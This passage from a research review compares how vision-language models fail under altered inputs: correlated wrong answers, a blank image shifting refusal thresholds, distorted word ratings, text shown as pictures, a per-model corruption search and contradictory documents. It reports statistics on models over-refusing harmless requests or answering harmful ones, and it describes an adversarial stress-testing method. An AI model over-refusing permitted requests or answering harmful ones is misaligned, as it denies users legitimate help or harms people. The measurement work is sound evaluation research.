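Hou and colleagues could also predict many failures in advance. They trained a classifier on the internal state of a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, after it read the question and image. Given one question that a commercial model would fail and one that it would not, the classifier ranked the first as more likely to fail about 80% of the time, without using any output from the three commercial models. A single classifier for all three did about as well as three separate ones. Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from features that make questions hard for VLMs generally, as in the coin-toss example. The overlap alone can't show whether the models also share more specific weaknesses.

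### The same wrong answer

Much larger comparisons exist for models that answer in text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, the paper measures how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

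In the collection of 349 models, average agreement was 42%, compared with 12.7% if models chose among the wrong options at random. In the other collection, it was 60%, compared with 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

A VLM can inherit errors from its language model. For example, when a version of Llama 3.2 that accepts images and a related text-only Llama 3.1 model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

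These percentages only cover questions that both models failed, so they measure how often the models give the same wrong answer, not how often they fail on the same items. Two models could rarely fail together and still agree every time they did. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are usually more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make the best models agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

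The researchers' hiring experiment comes closer to testing whether many models reject the same items. They had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings were independent, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from 20 firms. With the language models, around 20% got none. Some firms would have drawn the same model, but even 13 independent rankings would leave out only about 2%. A rejection is not necessarily an error, and the experiment used no images. Still, it shows that many models can all reject the same items when their judgements are correlated.

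### Failures caused by a change to the input

All of these overlaps concern errors in general. Hou and colleagues compared the errors models made with the original image in place, not those caused by adding or altering an image. Two models could share half of their ordinary errors, and a blank picture could still change their answers on quite different questions. No published study seems to have compared these image-induced failures item by item on a large enough scale to settle whether models share them.

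The closest test is a small one by Erol. He took 100 items that both a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M had answered correctly, and blurred the images slightly. Each model then failed on three, and his statistical test shows that these were different items, so the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of failures was 0.

The absence of shared failures is weak evidence, because two independent models with three failures each would have none in common about 91% of the time. Even if each failure had a 50% chance of being shared, there would be no overlap about one time in eight. The result is evidence against nearly identical failure sets for this pair of models and this degree of blur, but not against moderate overlap.

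*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) compares more models, but it measures their sensitivity to blurring rather than their errors. Zhang blurred the part of each image that the question asked about and recorded how much this changed a model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Zhang then ranked the items by the size of the change for each of six VLMs. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.40 over the 15 pairs, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. It was 0.51 for models from the same family and 0.37 for models from different families.

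Models therefore agree to some extent on which items are sensitive to blur, but a large shift is not necessarily a failure, because it may leave the answer unchanged or correct a wrong one. Part of the correlation may also come from the procedure. When the software could not locate the relevant part of an image, Zhang blurred the whole image, which had a far stronger effect. Every model would then have received this stronger blur on the same items.

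Data for a better test already exist. Omar and colleagues had their 13 models label 200 sentences with and without an image they were told to ignore, and published all the labels. Adding an image changed about 20% of them. If two models each changed 40 labels, about 8 of the changes would fall on the same sentences by chance, so an overlap of 20 would be clearly above chance. To obtain failure sets, a researcher would keep only the sentences that both models labelled correctly without the image. The models agreed with the human majority only 54.4% of the time, so this would leave well under 200 sentences for any pair.

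## One unneeded image, different effects on different models

An image unrelated to the task is a good test for shared weaknesses because every model can receive the same one. Researchers have attached such images to requests that a model might refuse, single words that it has to rate, and multiple-choice questions. The images affected most of the models but often shifted their responses in different directions.

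### A white canvas and the decision to refuse

Zhang and colleagues took 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones from the public test set OR-Bench. They sent each request with and without a white canvas. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, labelled every reply as a refusal or an answer.

They needed both kinds of request because a single refusal rate is ambiguous. A model that starts refusing more harmful requests may have become better at recognising harm, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

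d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and c is the refusal threshold. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily. The effect of an image is the shift

Δ = c(text only) − c(with image)

A positive shift means that the image made the model stricter. (The researchers add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each number of requests, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%.)

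Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, refused 40.0% of the harmless requests and 90.1% of the harmful ones when they were sent as plain text, so c was −½(−0.25 + 1.29), or −0.52. With the canvas it refused 74.1% and 96.8%, and c fell to −1.25. The shift toward stricter refusal is therefore +0.73. The model also became worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, with d′ falling from 1.53 to 1.19.

The canvas made 10 of the 22 settings stricter and 7 looser. In the other 5, the 95% interval for the shift included zero. The table shows seven of the settings. Its third column gives the shift when the researchers added neutral filler text of the same length instead of an image.

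| Setting | Shift with canvas | Shift with filler text | Harmless requests refused, without → with canvas | Harmful requests refused, without → with canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +0.76 | +0.24 | 5.8% → 23.0% | 71.0% → 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.73 | −0.01 | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.69 | +0.85 | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning off | −0.05 | +0.29 | 19.9% → 19.5% | 79.8% → 77.1% |
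| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | +0.10 | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | −0.85 | −0.09 | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | −0.95 | −0.19 | 22.9% → 3.0% | 90.7% → 71.0% |

The largest increase in refusal rate was 34.1 points, for Qwen3-VL-2B on harmless requests, and the largest decrease was 32.5 points, for LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean on harmful ones. The other of the study's two versions of LLaVA 1.5 became stricter.

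These shifts are unlikely to be noise. When the researchers repeated the comparison in 15 of the settings with a clear shift, 14 of the shifts were within 0.05 of their first value and the other was within 0.08. They also had a second model judge the replies. Both judges found a clear shift in 16 settings, and they agreed on its direction in all 16.

The 10 to 7 split is weak evidence of how common each direction is among VLMs in general, because it depends on which models the researchers chose. Four of the ten stricter settings are Qwen3-VL models of different sizes and two are Kimi-VL models, while MiMo-VL-7B-RL counts twice among the looser ones. The study also covers only open models, and commercial services may have extra filters.

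In 14 settings the canvas clearly changed refusals of both harmless and harmful requests, and in all 14 the two moved in the same direction, so a shift either way has a benefit and a drawback. Gemma-3-12B refused more than three times as many harmless requests with the canvas, but it also refused more harmful ones. The canvas had little apparent benefit for Pixtral-12B, which refused half as many harmful requests and slightly more harmless ones. For models that refused fewer harmful requests, the drop is an upper limit on the increase in harmful answers, because the researchers did not check whether the answers contained anything harmful.

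In four of the five settings without a clear shift, all with Qwen models, the refusal rate on harmless requests still changed clearly. For example, Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off refused 71.1% of harmless requests with the canvas and 81.4% without it.

The fifth is GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off, whose refusal rate on harmless requests moved by only 0.4 points. But the width of Zhang and colleagues' confidence interval, which depends on how many decisions changed, implies that the model reversed its decision on roughly 220 of the 1,319 harmless requests. About 110 changed in each direction, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Some of these decisions would probably also have changed between two identical runs.

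### Is it the image or the extra length?

In most settings, the close match between the canvas and the single photograph did not depend on the choice of photograph. Zhang and colleagues also rotated through twenty everyday photographs, attaching each to a twentieth of the requests. Across the 22 settings, the shifts with these photographs had a correlation of 0.93 with the canvas's shifts.

Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct was the main exception among the stricter models. The canvas raised its refusal rate on harmful requests from 72.5% to 86.1%, but the twenty photographs lowered it slightly, to 69.2%. The image's content evidently affected this model.

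The size and number of images mattered less. The researchers tried small and large canvases and sets of four small ones, which took up between 194 and 4,160 tokens depending on the model. They tested these in 15 settings with a clear shift, and no canvas or set reversed the shift's direction. In 11 of the 12 settings where a canvas smaller than the standard one was available, the smallest canvas produced at least 77% of the standard shift.

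An image also makes the input longer, which might itself change a model's behaviour. But in 11 of the 15 settings, filler text of the same length did not reproduce the image's effect. The filler's effect was much weaker in nine of these and went in the opposite direction in the other two, Pixtral-12B and GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning on. The filler's position does not seem to explain the difference. The filler came before the request and the image usually came after it, but when the filler was moved to the image's place, the image still had a clearly larger effect in 10 of 12 settings.

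In the remaining four settings (Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3.5-8B with reasoning on and off, and MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off), the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image did, or further. In these settings, the added length, rather than the image, may have caused the shift. So two models that both became stricter, such as Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-2B, may have done so for different reasons.

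### A dispute over how much the image matters

The slightly earlier *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open VLMs and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues quote this conclusion and call it incorrect.

The earlier study has good evidence for its conclusion. Li and colleagues sent ten models 472 harmful requests with no image, a blank image, and six other kinds of image. They also paired the same images with safe requests. Without an image, the models refused between 79.2% and 99.6% of the harmful requests but only 0.9% to 6.1% of the safe ones. Switching from safe to harmful requests therefore raised the refusal rate by roughly 80 to 97 points. Adding a blank image changed refusals of harmful requests by less than 4 points in seven of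 the ten models. The largest changes were a rise of 10.0 points in Qwen3-VL-2B and a fall of 7.4 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Even with a harmful image, nine of the ten models refused fewer than 26% of safe requests.

However, the way Li and colleagues selected their requests left little room for an image to change the refusal rate. They kept a harmful request only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as text. Most of these requests are far from the point where a model is about equally likely to refuse or comply, so the same shift of the threshold changes the refusal rate much less. A shift of +0.5 raises the rate from 50% to 69%, but from 98% to only 99.5%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion applies to requests that models readily refuse. The harmless requests in the later study were written to sound risky, and individual models refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of them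 as text.

The two studies got quite similar results where they tested the same model on harmful requests. With a blank image, refusals by Qwen3-VL-2B rose by 10.0 points in the earlier study and by 6.7 in the later one. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rises were 1.5 and 1.6 points. InternVL3.5-8B refused slightly less in the earlier study and, with reasoning off, 5.8 points less in the later one.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about the word "primarily", and on that point the later study's figures support Li and colleagues. In all 22 settings, d′, which reflects the difference that the text makes, was larger than the shift that the canvas caused. But the image still matters, and a safety test that used only clear-cut harmful requests would have missed most of its effect.

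Li and colleagues found that a random everyday photograph made all ten models refuse safe requests more often, usually with a much larger effect than a blank image. This result fits less well with the idea that all images act alike. Refusals by Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 6.1% to 15.3% with a blank image and to 37.1% with a photograph. One possible explanation is that a model sometimes replies that the photograph is unrelated to the question, and the judge counts this as a refusal.

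The image also mattered more when the text referred to it. Li and colleagues paired harmful photographs with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. The models refused between 10.4% and 93.4% of these requests.

### Rating words with a picture attached

Refusal is unusual in that a model can go wrong in two opposite ways. Jiang and colleagues tested a task with a numerical answer, which shows both the direction and the size of each error. Five VLMs rated how concrete 2,082 English words are on a scale from 1 to 5, and how easily 2,108 words call up a mental image on a scale from 1 to 7. Psychologists had already collected human ratings of these words, and the researchers measured each model's error as the root mean square difference:

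error = √(average of (model's rating − human rating)²)

The researchers used six image conditions because the matching photographs came from two sources, ImageNet and Wikimedia Commons. They worded the question five ways and averaged the answers. The table shows the errors for the 1,023 low-imagery words, which are words that people find hard to picture.

| Model | No image | White | Noise | Mismatched photo | ImageNet match | Wikimedia match |
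|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 1.91 | 2.67 | 2.57 |
| InternVL3 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 0.74 | 1.36 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 2.03 | 2.63 | 3.04 | 2.96 | 3.07 | 3.06 |
| Pixtral | 2.68 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.53 | 2.34 | 2.24 |

All five models did better with a white image than with either kind of matching photograph. The same was true when they rated the concreteness of abstract words, although LLaVA 1.5's advantage there was a negligible 0.002. On the full list of words, all five models gave higher imagery ratings with matching photographs than with no image. This helps with words that are easy to picture but makes the ratings worse for words that aren't.

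The effects differed much more between models when the images carried no information. Noise nearly doubled InternVL3's error over all the concreteness words, from 0.88 to 1.70, but more than halved its error on low-imagery words. The average direction of the errors shows that noise made InternVL3's ratings much lower, which is more accurate for a word like "justice" but far too low for a word like "table". Gemma 3 behaved similarly, but noise raised LLaVA 1.5's imagery ratings.

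A white image reduced Pixtral's error on abstract words from 1.56 to 0.70, but its error on concrete words rose from 0.58 to 1.08, again because its ratings fell. Across all the concreteness words, the white image reduced Pixtral's error but increased the errors of Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

Images had little effect on LLaVA 1.5's concreteness ratings, and its overall error stayed between 1.36 and 1.38 in all six conditions. But even with no image, the correlation between its ranking of the words and the human ranking was only 0.04, so it had little accuracy for an image to reduce. A model that does this poorly without an image should not count as evidence that some VLMs resist the effect.

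To test whether photographs also sway people, Jiang and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how easily 500 of the words call up an image, with either a white image or a matching ImageNet photograph on the screen. Each person rated 100 words and saw no word twice. The researchers compared these ratings with the older human ratings, as they had done for the models.

| Source of ratings | Error on low-imagery words, white image | Error on low-imagery words, ImageNet photo | Average change in rating, all words |
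|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.24 | 1.43 | +0.39 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.58 | 2.65 | +1.15 |
| InternVL3 | 1.33 | 1.89 | +0.70 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 2.61 | 3.05 | +0.51 |
| Pixtral | 1.19 | 2.63 | +1.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.62 | 2.32 | +1.02 |

People gave higher ratings when they saw a photograph, so part of the effect is not specific to VLMs. But error on low-imagery words rose significantly more for each of the five models than for people.

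Poor photographs account for some of this, because abstract ideas are hard to picture. The researchers judged 26.6% of the photographs for low-imagery words to be unrelated or misleading, against 3.9% for high-imagery words. When a photograph was unrelated, people raised their ratings by only 0.05 on average, while the models raised theirs by between 0.30 and 1.65. The researchers sorted the photographs themselves and agreed only moderately with one another, so these figures are rough. Pixtral's increase of 1.65 is still far too large to be explained by a few mislabelled photographs.

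### Multiple-choice questions and text-only versions of unsafe requests

Two other studies compared more models but provide weaker evidence about an unneeded image. Cai and colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice questions that they could answer from the text alone, and attached an unrelated photograph or a plain black or white canvas. Performance fell noticeably with an irrelevant image, but it collapsed in the reverse case, when misleading text accompanied a question about a picture.

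The researchers describe the pattern as consistent across tasks and model sizes, which suggests that an unneeded image hurts many models' performance in ordinary question answering as well as in refusals. However, two models could look more alike on this kind of test than they do on refusals, because every wrong answer lowers accuracy equally. A model that becomes too strict and one that becomes too lax would both lose points.

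*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on requests that look harmless until the text and the picture are combined. In one example, a user who wants to spray vegetables asks whether "these" can go in the sprayer together, and only the picture shows what "these" are. It also tested 13 of the models on a text-only version, in which Google's Gemini had merged the picture and the question into a single sentence. Another model judged whether each reply was safe.

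The share of safe replies was lower with images in 12 of the 13 models, by up to 13.8 points in Ovis2.5-9B. In MiniCPM-4.5 it was 4.7 points higher. The falls of 0.2 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 1.2 points in Qwen3-VL-4B are too small to mean much, since they correspond to about 2 and 13 replies out of the 1,087 in the safety part of the test.

Ten of the 13 scores fell substantially, which is much closer agreement than in the white-canvas study, but *CSR-Bench* makes a different comparison. Its picture supplies half of the request, so a model that does not recognise a bottle of bleach will miss the danger, while the merged sentence may name the bleach. The lower scores could come from poor recognition, difficulty in combining text and picture, or the presence of an image, and the test cannot separate these causes.

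Liu and colleagues also report that all 13 models refused harmless requests more often when the requests included images. This finding is less reliable because for nine of the models the paper gives two different scores for the same test with images. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scores 63.1% in one place and 84.1% in another.

### A shared condition, but different failures

Of the four grades of sharing, these studies best support a shared harmful condition. An unneeded image caused new errors in most of the models tested, on several kinds of task. However, the image doesn't necessarily affect every model the same way, and it can help a model on one task while harming it on another. The same kind of white image halved Pixtral-12B's refusals of harmful requests but also more than halved its error in rating abstract words.

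Whether models fail on the same kinds of item depends on the task. For low-imagery words, all five models that rated them did worse with a matching photograph than with a white image. On the refusal test, the white canvas did not make the models fail on the same kind of request. Models that became stricter mostly failed by refusing harmless requests, and models that became looser mostly failed by answering harmful ones.

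None of these studies compares models' failures item by item, but the figures from Zhang and colleagues are detailed enough to set a limit for individual pairs. They report the change in each refusal rate and, on a logarithmic scale, the ratio of newly refused to newly answered requests. Together these give approximate counts:

| New failures with the white canvas | Qwen3-VL-2B | LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | Most they could share |
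|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests newly refused | 491 | 27 | 27 |
| Harmful requests newly answered | 10 | 229 | 10 |
| Total | 501 | 256 | 37 |

The two models could share at most 37 failures out of at least 720, a maximum Jaccard overlap of about 0.05. This limit rises to about 0.10 if we count only the requests that both models handled correctly as text. For this pair, the same white canvas almost always caused failures on different requests.

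The limit is so low because the two models moved in opposite directions. It does not apply when both models became stricter, as Qwen3-VL-2B and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking did. Those two could have failed on many of the same harmless requests or on few. Zhang and colleagues plan to release the label for every request, which would let readers calculate the overlap for every pair of settings.

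## Text shown as pictures, blurred images and misspelled prompts

A model can ignore a picture unrelated to the request, but not one that contains the question or a blurred photograph in which it has to find an object. Altering a necessary input lowers most models' accuracy, but by very different amounts, and a model that handles the change well on one task may do badly on another.

### The same question in three formats

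Van Sprang and colleagues gave 15 models each question as typed text, as a picture of that text, and with one part typed and the rest in a picture. They took questions from MMLU (school and professional subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems). They also generated 150 new equation puzzles, which no model could have seen in training. The main results cover only correctly transcribed items.

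Their consistency rate is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in all three formats. With N for the number of questions,

consistency rate = |{x : f(x_text) = f(x_picture) = f(x_mixed)}| / N

Averaged over the four tests, the rate ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini.

The rate counts matching answers whether they are right or wrong. On GSM-Symbolic, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny gave matching answers to 20.3% of the questions but got only 0.7% right from pictures, so nearly all of its matching answers were wrong. A low rate can also result from guessing. A model that picks at random from four options gives the same answer all three times on only one question in 16. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's accuracy on MMLU was close to chance in every format.

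A better guide to failures is how often a model gets a question right in one format but wrong in another. Of the questions each model got right at least once, GPT-5-mini missed 8.7% in another format, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 40.3% and Phi-4 missed 82.3%.

The table shows accuracy on three of the tests, first with typed text and then with pictures.

| Model | MMLU | GSM-Symbolic | New equation puzzles |
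|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 47.0% → 31.4% | 76.5% → 54.5% | 13.3% → 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 81.6% → 78.4% | 79.4% → 50.5% | 42.7% → 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4% → 77.0% | 91.4% → 89.0% | 65.3% → 62.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 61.6% → 56.6% | 52.1% → 53.1% | 14.0% → 33.3% |
| InternVL3-14B | 82.9% → 83.0% | 91.2% → 93.0% | 73.3% → 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3% → 83.5% | 93.6% → 93.0% | 87.2% → 75.2% |

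Most models did better with typed text than with pictures of it, including 12 of the 15 on MMLU. The advantage was weaker on the equation puzzles, where six models did better with pictures. For three of those six the difference was only one or two puzzles, but InternVL3-2B solved 21 puzzles as text and 50 as pictures. With pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost 29 points on word problems and gained 7 on equations, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost almost nothing on word problems and 12 points on equations. Both tests are arithmetic, so even a fairly narrow category of question doesn't predict which models will do worse with pictures.

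Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, made a similar comparison with seven models and two picture formats. In one format, the picture contained everything, including the instruction. In the other, the instruction came as typed text beside the picture. These are the results for five of the models on GSM8K, another set of arithmetic word problems:

| Model | Typed text | Everything in the picture | Picture with typed instruction |
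|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 39.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% |

Typing the instruction made almost no difference to InternVL3.5-8B, helped Qwen3-VL-8B a little and ruined Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

Such unequal drops again limit how much two failure sets can overlap. When the picture contained the whole problem, InternVL3.5-8B got 4.7% of the problems wrong, while Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by 62.9 points. The Jaccard overlap between their failure sets is therefore at most 0.07, even if Qwen3-VL-8B failed on every problem that InternVL3.5-8B got wrong.

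### Why accuracy drops when words become pictures

Misreading seems the obvious explanation, but it explains little of the drop in the worst cases. When Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B transcribe each GSM8K picture and then gave it the transcript as a typed question, its accuracy rose from 30.7% to 94.8%. InternVL3-8B improved from 42.5% to 87.9%. Both models could evidently read the problems. (Transcribing first is not a dependable remedy, since it helped some models and hurt others in the tests by van Sprang and colleagues.)

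The main difference was how much the models wrote. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 617 characters for typed problems and 32 for pictures, which is too short to include any working. Sun and colleagues then trained the model on pictures of the problems, using its own worked answers to the typed versions as targets. Its accuracy on pictures rose to 92.7%, which is good evidence that the missing steps had caused the errors.

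This explanation fits some models better than others. Pixtral-12B's answers also became shorter, from 115 characters to 22, but its accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. It had solved almost none of the problems as text, so its accuracy could hardly fall. Van Sprang and colleagues asked every model to reason step by step in all formats, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite still lost those 29 points on word problems.

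Sun and colleagues also sorted 5,245 errors into types, using GPT-5.2 to propose categories and people to review them. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on typed text and 16.7% on pictures, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They conclude that pictures leave a model's knowledge and logic intact. The shares don't support so strong a conclusion, because a constant share of a larger number of errors still means more factual errors.

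Van Sprang and colleagues found that most models' accuracy varied by less than 2 points across three fonts, whereas Sun and colleagues found changes of up to 38 points. Sun's team attributes the difference to its focus on accuracy rather than consistency, but Van Sprang's team measured accuracy too. The choice of fonts is a more likely reason, since the largest drops in Sun's study came from a font that imitates handwriting. Another possible reason is that Van Sprang's team excluded items that a model had misread.

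Pictures of real documents gave different results again. Sun and colleagues tested five models on questions about scientific articles, and all five did better with images of the pages than with plain text. GPT-5.2's score rose from 51.9% to 77.3%. On questions about Wikipedia pages, InternVL3.5-8B's score fell from 98.0% to 84.0%, although showing it arithmetic problems as pictures had not changed its score.

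*TokenSwap* replaces words in a question with pictures of the things they name, such as "cards", "aces" and "gas tank" in one question. The benchmark has 1,516 questions from MMLU with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by an average of 19.6 points. The drop averaged 10.1 points for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and 25.5 points for the others.

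Two control experiments on nine of the models show where these losses arise. In the first, the researchers restored the original words and added blank white pictures of the same size. Accuracy stayed within 1 point of the text-only score for every model, so longer input can't explain the drop. In the second, they replaced each word with a picture of the written word. Seven models lost between 0.4 and 7.0 points, so most of their total loss came from difficulty recognising natural pictures. For the other two, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-1B, nearly all of the loss appeared in this second test. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 71.0% with typed words, 31.5% with pictures of the written words and 30.1% with pictures of the things themselves. Its drop therefore probably has a different cause from the drop in the seven models.

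How much performance a model loses on one kind of picture doesn't always predict how much it loses on another. When the researchers put the same kinds of pictures into 73 arithmetic problems, the nine models' losses had a correlation of 0.98 with their losses on the main benchmark. But for the eight models that had also taken SEAM, a test that uses chess positions, chemical structures, music and graphs, the correlation between SEAM and main benchmark losses was −0.03. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

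*TokenSwap* reports that 11 of the 42 models answered the question about cards and a gas tank correctly with words but incorrectly with pictures. The researchers chose this question as an illustration, so it can't show how common such shared failures are. Some of these failures may also be due to unclear pictures. When two people chose from four possible meanings for each of 213 pictures, one misidentified 8% and the other 11%.

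### Searching for each model's weak points

The tests described so far apply the same kind of change for every model. MoST, a testing tool by Weissl and colleagues, tailors the corruption to each model. The model must return the coordinates of the boxes it draws around objects in a strict format called JSON.

The tool can combine 12 image corruptions with 8 prompt corruptions. Each candidate is a list of severities between 0 and 1, one per corruption, with a limit of 1 on the total. The search for a single photograph proceeds as follows:

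1. The tool creates 50 mild candidates at random, applies each to the photograph and prompt, and collects the model's boxes.
2. It gives each candidate three scores, all of which it tries to make small: how well the model's boxes match the correct ones, how much the image has changed, and how much the meaning of the prompt has changed.
3. It keeps the candidates that offer the best trade-offs, combines and varies them, and tests the new ones.
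4. It stops when a candidate reduces the box score to 0.25 or less with sufficiently small changes, or after 100 rounds, by which time it may have tested 5,050 candidates.

In symbols, with i for the image, p for the prompt and a prime for the altered version, the scores are

f₁ = (total overlap of the matched boxes) / max(number of predicted boxes, number of correct boxes)

f₂ = ‖i − i′‖ / √(number of colour values in the image)

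f₃ = 1 − cos(ψ(p), ψ(p′))

Each pair of matched boxes adds its overlap score, from 0 to 1, to the total. The function ψ turns a prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, so f₃ is 0 when the two prompts mean the same thing.

Weissl and colleagues ran the search in three ways, corrupting only the image, only the prompt, or both. They used 100 photographs for each of four kinds of scene, and they tested a model on a photograph only if the model's boxes scored at least 0.5 before any corruption. The table gives the results for photographs of a single object. A failure is any badly placed box, missing box or output that the software could not parse.

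| Model | Eligible photographs | Image only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 6.3% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 32 | 78.1% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 52 | 84.6% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 96 | 20.8% | 100% | 84.4% |

The contrast between Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 is especially large, although their language models are related. When only badly placed boxes count as failures, corrupting the image succeeded on 4.2% of the eligible photographs for Qwen3-VL and 78.1% for InternVL3.5. Misspelled and otherwise altered prompts worked against both models.

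Kimi-VL, by contrast, mostly failed by returning invalid JSON. On scenes with several kinds of object, corrupting both inputs led it to misplace boxes in 16% of cases, but the failure rate rose to 92% when malformed output was included. Either error would break a program that needs the coordinates, but malformed output doesn't show that the model couldn't locate the object. Counting all failures together makes Kimi-VL look much like InternVL3.5, which mostly put the box in the wrong place.

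Some of the altered prompts may also have been unfair. When people attempted the same tasks, they rejected 21.6% of the cases built against Qwen3-VL because the prompt was unclear. Across the four models, people judged between 60% and 76% of the cases clear enough to attempt, and on those they placed boxes much more accurately than the models did. They agreed only weakly about which cases were clear.

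The results show that the four models differ in sensitivity, but not that they fail on entirely different photographs. The search ran separately for each model, so the same photograph might have ended up foggy for one and pixelated for another. The eligible photographs also differed between models. The 4.2% for Qwen3-VL is 4 photographs out of 95, and the 78.1% for InternVL3.5 is 25 out of 32. Those 4 photographs could all be among the 25, or none of them could be.

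It is also unclear how the different pools affected the comparison. If InternVL3.5 qualified only on the easiest photographs, the figures understate its weakness, but if it barely reached 0.5 on many of its photographs, even a mild corruption could have pushed it below that threshold. For this reason, Weissl and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly. They also advise testers to corrupt images and prompts both separately and together.

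### The same stress for every model

*The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) tests four open models on the same 2,000 items. Each item has a photograph, a question such as "What color is the bus?", and a short document that contains the right answer. To mislead the models, the researchers add up to 20 copies of the document that differ only in the answer, such as "red" in one and "blue" in another. They also blur the photographs.

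| Model | Correct document only | With 20 misleading documents | Extra drop when the photograph is also blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.7% | 48.7% | 43.2 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.2% | 36.6% | 32.9 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 93.9% | 28.1% | 24.3 points |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 92.5% | 20.2% | 16.8 points |

The models were almost equally accurate on clean inputs, but their accuracy differed by up to 28 points on the misleading documents. Averaged over all the kinds of stress in the study, accuracy ranged from 41.3% to 59.9%.

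The last column shows how much worse blur and misleading documents are together than their separate effects would suggest. It is the negative of

I = [acc(blurred, 20) − acc(blurred, 0)] − [acc(clear, 20) − acc(clear, 0)]

where acc is accuracy and the number is how many misleading documents accompany the correct one. The two kinds of stress compound in all four models. Blur alone did no harm when the only document was correct, because the model could take the answer from there. Once the documents contradicted one another, the photograph was the only way to tell which was right.

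The figures imply that all four models ended up at roughly 5% to 10% accuracy under both kinds of stress, so InternVL3-8B had the largest extra drop because it started from the highest accuracy. A larger drop therefore doesn't mean a weaker model. These failures were also avoidable, since the models were right about 44% to 50% of the time when given only the heavily blurred photographs, without any documents.

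With accuracy this low, the models must fail on some of the same items. Any two of the four models share new failures on at least about 69% of the 2,000 items. But models that failed independently at these rates would share at least as many, so the overlap is not evidence that the models have a common weakness on particular items. Basavaraj and Chandel have released every model's answer to every item, and the milder conditions would allow a much better test.

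The models differed more when a single document contradicted a clear photograph. InternVL3-8B switched 34.8% of its correct answers to the document's false claim, and LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B switched 71.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the researchers tested on 500 of the items, switched 34.1%.

To find out whether a model relies too much on text, Basavaraj and Chandel compare it with an ideal observer that weighs each source by the strength of its evidence. They measure how far the photograph alone and the document alone move the model between two answers, and then how far both together move it:

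combined shift = w_I × (shift from the image) + w_T × (shift from the text)

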